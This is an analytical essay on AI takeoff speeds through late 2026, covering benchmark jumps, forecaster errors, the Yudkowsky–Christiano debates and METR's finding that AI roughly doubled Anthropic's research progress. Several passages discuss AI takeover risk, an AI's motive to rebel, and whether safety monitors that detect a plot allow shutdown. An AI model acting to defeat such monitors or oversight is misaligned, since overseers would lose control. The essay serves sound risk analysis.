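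The most discussed candidate for a break from smooth progress in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April, citing a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

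The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search. In curl, heavily audited software that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Outsiders also saw a larger jump than Anthropic's own engineers would have, because the intermediate versions of Mythos Preview would have shown the same progress in smaller steps. One version saved partway through development performed about as well as GPT-5.5.

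A jump in one field did not necessarily mean a jump in general ability. *Claude Mythos #3* reports Naam's argument that Mythos broke Anthropic's trend on the Epoch index but not the industry's, because earlier Claude models had trailed OpenAI's and this one moved narrowly ahead. Greenblatt doubted that the comparison was meaningful. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin was undecided, but pointed out that even a straight line on a graph is compatible with a huge jump in practical impact.

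Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts finished a survey in 2020 that provides a historical comparison. They examined nearly forty technological trends for jumps equal to at least ten years of earlier progress, and found ten that were each clearly equal to more than a century. The largest came with the first nuclear weapons, which represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight. The researchers found no clear jump in energy per dollar. They had chosen many of the trends because a jump seemed likely, so their results show that large jumps happen but not how often.

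| Event | Measure | Approximate lead over the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 years |
| DeepMind's Go programs | Elo rating, as Christiano reckoned it | 10 years |
| o1-mini, 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 to 9 months, depending on the trend used |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 7 months |

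None of the language models in the table comes close to a discontinuity by the standard of AI Impacts, which requires a lead of ten years over the previous trend. This is good evidence that progress was smooth, but the standard becomes harder to meet as a trend gets steeper. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year lead requires a horizon about 145,000 times as long as expected. If it doubles every four months, the horizon has to be about a billion times as long. On that faster trend, even a seven-month lead means a horizon more than three times as long as expected. A difference of that size would matter if it decided whether an attack on a power grid succeeded, even if the graph looked smooth.

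### Forecasters who expected less

Professional forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through the company Hypermind. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters' median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%.

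The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and 80 experts, some of them in AI. Three years later, the institute checked the forecasts on four questions about AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Christiano had given 8% and Yudkowsky 16%, on slightly different terms.

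Superforecasters, like fast-takeoff theorists, were surprised by the speed of AI progress, and their Olympiad forecasts were further off than Yudkowsky's. They mostly extended past trends, and progress was faster than those trends implied, so their error can't be blamed on a belief in sudden jumps.

Some forecasts of time horizons were too high and others too low. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but METR's first estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra,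 2026).

Cotra had started from the long-run trend and raised the result slightly in case progress had sped up. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026; if it doubled every four months, it would reach about 48. Both curves are smooth, but switching from the first to the second moves the forecast from well below Cotra's median to above the 80th percentile.

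## 2025: what fast-takeoff proponents conceded and what they kept

By summer 2025, language models had performed somewhere between a weak human and the best human in many subjects for at least two years. Yudkowsky's old chart had placed the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. In August 2025, a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart's tiny gap was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism".

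He also defended himself, writing that the period in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1. He had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject.

Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years. Counting back that far from August 2025 gives May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, though Yudkowsky did not say where he started counting. The bet was presumably the one on the Mathematical Olympiad. Its result shows that AI crossed part of the range sooner than Christiano expected, but not that it crossed as quickly as the chart suggested.

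### Two claims in one chart

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and used to work at MIRI, brought the reply to LessWrong. He had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about how AI would go, and he thought they had never publicly addressed it. This confused another participant, Adam Scholl, who had understood the 2008 essay to mean that people can infer little about how much intelligence is possible from the differences in intelligence they are used to. Language models had not changed that. Shlegeris agreed, called his own reading sloppy and withdrew the criticism.

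Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had been right the first time and didn't need to retract anything. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been "wrong about how long it would take" to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He said he had not been talking about the vast space above Einstein.

Yudkowsky conceded that AI takes longer to cross the range of human ability than he had thought, but he kept his claim that it can become far more capable than the best human. The concession goes further than his earlier remarks.

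How much Yudkowsky conceded depends on how short a transition he had originally meant. One participant said that even if the transition took another ten years, two theoretical breakthroughs and a slump in AI research, the curve would still look close to vertical. Shlegeris replied that ten years is short on a cosmic scale, but that while working at MIRI he had understood Yudkowsky to mean days, weeks or months between AI that could do almost no intellectual work and AI that could overpower humanity. He thought many predictions that people around MIRI made at the time only made sense on that reading. The 2008 debate mostly supports his reading, although the phrase "weeks or hours" there referred only to the final explosion.

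### Timing the crossing in mathematics

Mathematics is a good subject for timing the crossing because a proof is either correct or not. In November 2026, 44 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859.

Other starting and finishing points give very different answers.

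| Model taken as the weak performer | Time to Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Time to the Riemann proof, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 62 months | 78 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 28 months | 44 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 14 months | 30 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 10 months | 26 months |

GPT-4's results show how hard it is to choose a starting point. OpenAI reported that it beat about 89% of test-takers on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, but did worse than roughly nine in ten entrants in the AMC 10, a contest for younger pupils. The end point is also hard to choose. Olympiad contestants are still at school, so a gold medal marks a level well below that of the best mathematicians. The Riemann proof may mark a level above theirs, since nobody had managed one unaided, or below it, if the people involved supplied something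 essential.

The shortest crossing in the table is ten months, far longer than weeks or the single month in Scott Alexander's example of the cow and the Riemann hypothesis. But 44 months is only about 5% of the time since 1950, so Yudkowsky's remark about AI's long history still holds if GPT-4 is the starting point.

Mathematics probably makes the crossing of the human range look quicker than it is elsewhere, because developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. There is no agreed date when the crossing began for general ability, and in 2025 several participants doubted that AI had reached the bottom of the range. One thought models were already better than the worst therapists and tutors, but suspected they couldn't yet replace even the worst workers in many other professions, which require months of reliable independent work. Others pointed out that models were below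 the village idiot in some respects and past Einstein in others.

### Why it took years

Even if the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same brain, developers needed years to get AI from the first's level of ability to the second's. The simplest explanation is that similar brains can differ widely in what they achieve, so the chart was never good evidence of how long that would take. One participant who had once accepted the chart's argument now thought this was its mistake.

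A more sympathetic explanation is that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with an enormous amount of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. On this account, adding knowledge improves performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so models cross the human range slowly, even though a small change in a brain might still separate a dunce from a genius. The evidence for this is that people need far less practice than programs do. After 1,000 games of Go or chess, a person has improved much more.

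A critic objected that developers have hardly tried to make game-playing programs learn from few games, because a program can easily generate more by playing against itself. The networks are also small, perhaps a hundredth the size of a language model, which may itself be a tenth to a hundredth the size of a brain. Larger networks learn more from the same data, so the comparison is weak evidence of what AI could do at the size of a brain.

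Thane Ruthenis, a regular writer on LessWrong, argued that progress slows after models reach roughly human level because they learn by imitation. Developers can get a model to that level quickly by training it on internet text written by ordinary people, but they have no comparable supply of text by geniuses. Ryan Greenblatt replied that METR's time horizons showed no such slowdown, since they had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it.

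Ruthenis was instead comparing progress within a training run to progress between runs. A single run takes a network from random numbers to roughly human ability in months, and then people spend years improving the method to get further. In the old theory, one run would go from nothing to superintelligence without stopping at the human level. Another participant suggested that the two agreed about the growth rates and were looking at different spans of time. That seems right, and it means the smooth line on METR's graph joins the end points of many separate training runs, in each of which ability rose very steeply. But the Riemann proof makes it hard to believe that models get stuck near the level of the people they imitate.

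The chart also had defenders. One thought it had correctly suggested that small adjustments to a shared design would separate the best models from mediocre ones, as with GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4. This defender also expected that the computing power used to train the best models of 2025 would be enough for superintelligence, given better algorithms that people could devise themselves. If so, going beyond Einstein's level would take little or no extra computing power, however much it had taken to reach that level.

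### A takeoff that may not have begun

One participant reread part of the 2021 conversations and gave a quick grade. They put Christiano mildly ahead because he had predicted more revenue and investment before AGI and steadier improvement in coding, but judged Yudkowsky's prediction about the Olympiad to be better. They thought Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia, though his comment seemed like an aside, and found Yudkowsky hard to grade because he had mostly declined to make confident predictions. The figures since then support this assessment, but they all describe the years before a takeoff.

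Scholl questioned whether those years were evidence about takeoff at all. As he remembered it, the old debate was mostly about how fast progress would be once AI was much more advanced than anything in existence. AI had not visibly affected world output, so Scholl thought that takeoff hadn't started under Christiano's test, which compares a four-year doubling of output with a one-year doubling.

Another participant thought takeoff had begun, but under conditions nobody had modelled. People used to picture takeoff as the time between AGI and superintelligence. Instead, programs that fell short of AGI were already better than most people at some things and were making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

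A reply used this to argue that takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own standard if it was under way in 2025, or if superintelligence was only a couple of years off. Christiano had expected superintelligence to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", with the economy growing by perhaps 50% a year, but by 2025 AI had barely changed the world.

Under his test, the world would need about two years of unprecedented growth before the first year in which output doubled. For example, two years of growth at today's 3%, followed by one at 30% and one at 50%, would just double world output in four years. Anyone who expects superintelligence to start an economic explosion in 2027 or 2028 is leaving almost no time for those two years of unprecedented growth.

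### How soon AI passes the professionals

Earlier in August 2025, MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI extinction risk, had set off another argument on LessWrong about the human range. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. The essay claimed that in board games and protein structure prediction, AI had spent "little or no time" at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. In Go, according to the essay, AI went from never beating the worst professional to never losing to the best in only a year.

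That is slightly too short. DeepMind's program first beat a professional in October 2015, and a later version won 60 online games in a row against leading players about fifteen months later, around New Year 2017. Greenblatt objected to the broader claim that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips people very soon afterwards. He thought this was false of chess, mathematics, essays, programming and recognising dogs in pictures, and mostly true of Go only if "doing Go at all" meant beating one of the thousand best professionals.

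A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic and gave some dates. Chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s and took about 40 years to become seriously superhuman. Go programs took about eight years from 2009, and programs that recognise dogs took about five from 2012.

The defender also argued that the change can still be sudden for any particular job. A company might need someone to pick out pictures of dogs with fewer than 10% errors. The best program of 2012 makes too many mistakes, but one from 2014 or 2015 meets the standard. That program is faster and cheaper than any person and never gets tired, so the company has no reason to hire a person. This is a good account of how people lose a task, but it doesn't show that one program goes on to outthink everybody, because a system can be a cheap, passable worker throughout the years it needs to become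 brilliant.

The defender proposed that the essay say "a handful of years" instead. Critics replied that this would change much more than one sentence. They argued that a few years with AI at roughly human level would give everyone warning of what was coming, let researchers study misbehaving AI while it was still weak enough to control, and give them much help from AI with safety research. One critic estimated that a window of three years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

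### Whether the danger depends on a jump

Shlegeris mainly objected that the essay left out this window. He argued that two years with human-level AI would change the situation so much that an honest account has to mention them, even if they would not save anybody. Someone who had helped edit the essay answered that it was a short introduction for people who had never heard of takeoff speeds, and that the distinction between fast and slow takeoff did not change what those readers should do. The editor was about 70% confident that most of the essay's points also held in a slow takeoff.

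Shlegeris gave an example of one that did not. The essay says that many of the problems of controlling superintelligence don't appear in weaker AI, so people will have to solve them on the "first critical try" with little time to experiment. A slow takeoff would give them that time.

Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress would help enough. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However much its keepers learn from the harmless baby, they can't rehearse applying those lessons to a dragon strong enough to burn the city down. He thought this was true whether the dragon matured in a day or in ten years, and even if there were a hundred dragons with different owners.

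He gave a numerical example in which two dozen things change between AI that cannot kill everyone and AI that can. Researchers notice early signs of twelve of these changes and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six they don't see coming. He concluded that everybody dies if those six changes cause a third of the researchers' safety measures to fail.

A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's example assumes every measure has to work. If six measures each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving, all six survive only 9% of the time, but at least one survives 99.9% of the time. Anyone who can shut down an AI as soon as a single monitor detects a plot needs only one working monitor. In practice, the measures probably share weaknesses, so the real chance that at least one survives is lower. But the example doesn't show that failure is likely unless the measures are all necessary,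 or fail together.

Shlegeris accepted that some risk always remains, but not that a difference between two situations makes failure probable, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He thought that AI's motive to rebel and its ability to succeed might arrive at very different levels of capability. If the motive comes much earlier, researchers can study rebellious AI while it is still too weak to succeed. If the ability comes much earlier, they can get help from AI that is more capable than they are and not yet hostile. Yudkowsky doubted that the important changes would be so conveniently spaced, and did not believe that companies would stop to fix each problem before going on.

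The dispute is therefore less about whether AI progress will be sudden or gradual. Yudkowsky's argument still works if takeoff is slow, but only with extra premises about how many things change at once and how recklessly companies behave. Those premises would hold almost automatically if capabilities jumped.

*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about the book's claim that its argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. The reviewer thinks an AI that gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level could almost certainly conquer humanity, but one that took ten years to become clearly smarter than any person probably could not, because people would have used other advanced AI to help build defences by then. The reviewer gives better than even odds that some alarming event will change AI policy significantly,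 but would put this at about 5% under MIRI's old picture of foom. The reviewer still expects a takeoff fast enough that the book will look overconfident rather than foolish.

### Saving the sudden takeoff for another kind of AI

Yudkowsky's concession was about language models. Someone who thinks superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI can accept everything on METR's graph and still expect a sudden takeoff. Steven Byrnes took this position in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), which develops the distinction he had made in the argument about revenue.

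Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent, and that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains undiscovered. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

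He expects an AI built on the same principles to need very little computing power, and guesses it would take a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A thousandth of that is about 2 × 10^22, which he thinks a single gaming graphics card might eventually be able to perform.

He also expects the new kind of AI to need very little research once it does anything impressive. Imitating text gives language models useful abilities early, but then makes further progress hard. The new kind would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go. Once it reached the level of a competent person, going far beyond that would take hardly any more effort. Byrnes estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with millions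 in the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes language models. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, his upper limit for how long the change would take. If no further research were needed, it would happen within one training run.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't rely on recursive self-improvement to argue for a fast takeoff. Bostrom proposed that the speed at which intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff from language models think improvement will get harder, but that AI researchers will increase the effort faster than the difficulty rises. Byrnes thinks improvement will suddenly become easy. He argues that by the time an AI is brilliant at AI research, it will be brilliant at everything else too, and the dangerous transition will already be over.

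Byrnes responds to the objection that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare but says they happen, and gives wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples. He also argues that a problem can stay open for a long time and still have an elegant solution, citing the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in June 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

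The most detailed reply under the post argued that a simple idea can take years to develop. Thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's models still took many years of research. The reply predicted that the first versions of the new method would be inefficient, and that developers would run them on huge clusters, probably combined with language models and also trained on human text. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far larger machine to train a system that automated much of AI research. The new method might speed up the existing trend without causing a sudden jump.

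The critic also used AlphaGo Zero to estimate the gap between a skilled player and a strongly superhuman one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely human players differ. A skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above it. The program gained perhaps two to four standard deviations with each tenfold increase in computing power, so closing the gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI at the level of top humans, the critic expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase, so closing the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times as much.

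These figures don't settle the matter, because Byrnes's starting estimate is so low. Three hundred times 2 × 10^22 is 6 × 10^24, less than a third of what GPT-4 used, and any large company could supply that immediately. Forty thousand times as much would be about 40 times GPT-4's total, a serious obstacle for a small group but not for the biggest developers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how inefficient the early versions will be. The critic imagines them needing a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, then improving over years. Byrnes challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that lets an AI look impressive but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. The critic answers that this inefficiency is the bottleneck, which is at least as plausible as a bottleneck that disappears all at once.

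Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff, but on a longer timeline. He guesses that the new kind of AI will arrive in five to 25 years, between 2030 and 2050, and he doesn't see the early success of language models as a reason to expect it sooner. Language models could still prove him wrong. He wrote in 2025 that imitation has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, beyond which it is unclear how to make AI much better. Seventeen months later, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody knew how to do. That is evidence against a low ceiling, though by then developers had added a lot of training that isn't imitation. Byrnes says language models will never be able to do some things, such as found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

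## Late 2026: signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Byrnes's sudden takeoff needs a new kind of AI, but in the older argument, any AI that is good enough at AI research could start recursive self-improvement, including a language model. Yudkowsky told Patel in 2023 that a foom would begin, at the latest, when AI became better than people at building AI. In the second half of 2026, METR sent staff into Anthropic to find out how much AI was already contributing to that work.

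METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR also thinks AI is now the main reason.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

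The team measured ability with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's newest models are roughly eleven months ahead of the old trend.

METR's baseline trend was already steep, since it begins at almost the same time that Ho and colleagues found the pace of progress across the industry had nearly doubled. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's models are now improving between three and four times as fast as the industry's did in 2023, though this comparison is rough because the two indices use different data.

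The figure of 1.9 also depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would explain the gap. Overall, METR judges the factor to be about two, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

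The unreleased models in METR's data show that progress has sped up, because they keep improving faster than the old trend. The models Anthropic has released don't show this on their own. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with the same slope before and after. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits METR's data quite well. If that is correct, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure, and part of the gain came all at once. Even so, the whole lead over the old trend is under a year, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

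### How much of it is AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Other factors probably mattered more when progress first sped up in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so the redacted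 material may strengthen the case but not settle it.

Two other details bear on how far to trust the report. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. In the report's favor, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. That understatement makes it harder to dismiss the result as marketing.

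The measurement covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have doubled. People still do the most important parts of training a model, and METR says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to them on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

### How a smooth curve turns upward

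An improvement in AI can shorten the wait for the next one, even if no single improvement is large. Suppose developers working without help from AI would make a certain gain in AI ability every six months, and each such gain makes research 25% faster.

| Gain | Speed of research | Months needed | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 1.25 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| 3rd | 1.56 | 3.8 | 14.6 |
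| 4th | 1.95 | 3.1 | 17.7 |
| 5th | 2.44 | 2.5 | 20.2 |
| 10th | 7.45 | 0.8 | 26.8 |

Each wait is four fifths as long as the one before, so the total can never exceed 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. Taken literally, this means ability becomes infinite two and a half years after the start. In practice, something such as a shortage of chips would stop it. During the first year and a half, people would see research speed up to about twice its original pace, with no sudden break.

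The curve would start to look jumpy later on, at least from outside the company. If the company released a model every two months, the improvement from the month 27 model to the month 29 model would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Each step inside the company would still be the same size.

This example assumes that each gain is no harder to find than the last. If each gain takes 25% more work than the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and progress continues in a straight line. If each takes 20% more work, the curve still turns upward, but the limit moves from two and a half years to twelve and a half. At 30% more, progress slows down. The example shows why Yudkowsky thought his "soft takeoff keyhole", the range of returns that keeps growth gradual, was narrow. It also shows that a process with returns slightly above that range can take more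 than a decade to explode.

METR's single figure for the past year isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because a company whose research had permanently doubled in speed would produce the same figure as one partway down the table.

### From doubled progress to tenfold research

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

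Cotra starts from the fact that a model's ability comes partly from more training computation and partly from better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, any acceleration has to come from algorithms. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, they must improve three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She allows for a range of two to three times.

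Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stays the same, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have also used up the easier ideas. Cotra concludes that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

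Squaring makes this result very sensitive to the starting figure. If progress has sped up only 1.4-fold, as it has with all developers included, and AI is responsible for 80% of that, the same steps give a labour speed-up of about 2.6 before any allowance for harder ideas. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, derived a similar minimum from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. A speed-up of 2.6 would still be remarkable, but unlike a speed-up of 10, it would not suggest that AI is close to contributing more to the research than humans do.

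Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research must be a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, the company said it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

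### The new forecasts

Cotra's most striking conclusion is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. The example above shows how much this conclusion depends on whether the acceleration compounds.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project did the most detailed work on what METR's figures imply for dates. They calculated that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That puts the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought extreme. They then asked when a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI, even if those researchers were the world's best.

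| Method | Date for an AI that replaces the best human researchers |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending how much each further index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
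| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it down.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend data from one company over a short period. The February 2027 date needs particular caution. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on the model where it has just failed. When the forecasters also require the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates move later.

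Greenblatt was also surprised, having expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% during the year. Mowshowitz thinks people should have expected it, since six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5. Still, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year, which he considers only a serious possibility.

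Christiano, once the leading gradualist, now holds a very similar view. Besides giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, he told Patel that the risk of AI taking over in that time is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers press ahead without precautions. His main short-term worry is that automation will rapidly increase the quality and quantity of labour going into AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Christiano was talking about how society would cope, and had just said that people would probably have to slow the process down somehow. He wasn't retracting his view that ability improves gradually, but such a transition would be much less reassuring than many people had taken the word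 "slow" to imply.

### A shorter timeline is not yet an explosion

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers the evidence strong that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and moderate that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Readers of METR's report tend to treat these two conclusions as one.

He divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first link looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in ability brought a large increase in useful labour.

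The second link has changed less. Economists had argued that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra labour from helping much, and a doubling of progress refutes the strongest versions of that argument. But Davidson always thought it more plausible that the shortage would start to slow progress later, and the new data don't test that. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to find them. METR reports finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against both worries, though Anthropic removed the details.

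As for the third link, some recent progress, for instance from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected. Something must have made progress faster, so anyone who doubts that AI did should conclude that this link is stronger than they thought.

### Reasons for doubt

METR's tests in November found models weaker at tasks that require judgment. That is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because an assistant that writes code, runs experiments and finds errors can make a good researcher far faster even if it contributes no good ideas. But the forecasts for 2027 depend on AI soon choosing research directions as well as the best people do. In Ron Bodkin's model, the date moves from mid-2027 to 2029 if AI's research judgment improves more slowly.

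Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds it more plausible that AI will automate AI research than that this will cause an explosion in progress. He told Patel that his main disagreement with Christiano and with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, is over the "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data until ten years of progress fit into about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil expects each new gain to become harder to find, which would offset the extra speed before long. One year of data from one company can't rule out a software-only singularity, and Erdil and Kokotajlo both think that even a one-in-five chance is high enough that governments need a plan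 for it.

### Five days or several months

The evidence from 2026 bears on one old disagreement. Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it became great at it, while Yudkowsky, drawing on his reactor comparison, thought the mediocre stage might last only five days. The forecasters estimate that AI may already have been speeding up progress by about 20% in May 2026. They put the speedup at 70% in November, when AI still couldn't do the most important parts of the work alone. So the mediocre stage has lasted at least six months, long enough for METR's team to move in and study it.

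Christiano was right about the order, and five days now looks far too short. Yudkowsky could reply that the process still depends on people, so the reactor in his analogy has not reached its critical point, and everything so far is the slow warming he expected first. His 2008 account did allow for a long period in which human programmers drove progress. But if he makes that reply, he can't also count the acceleration of 2026 as the foom he predicted. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, the whole stage will have lasted one or two years, which is much more warning than five days but still short compared with the time it takes to pass a treaty.

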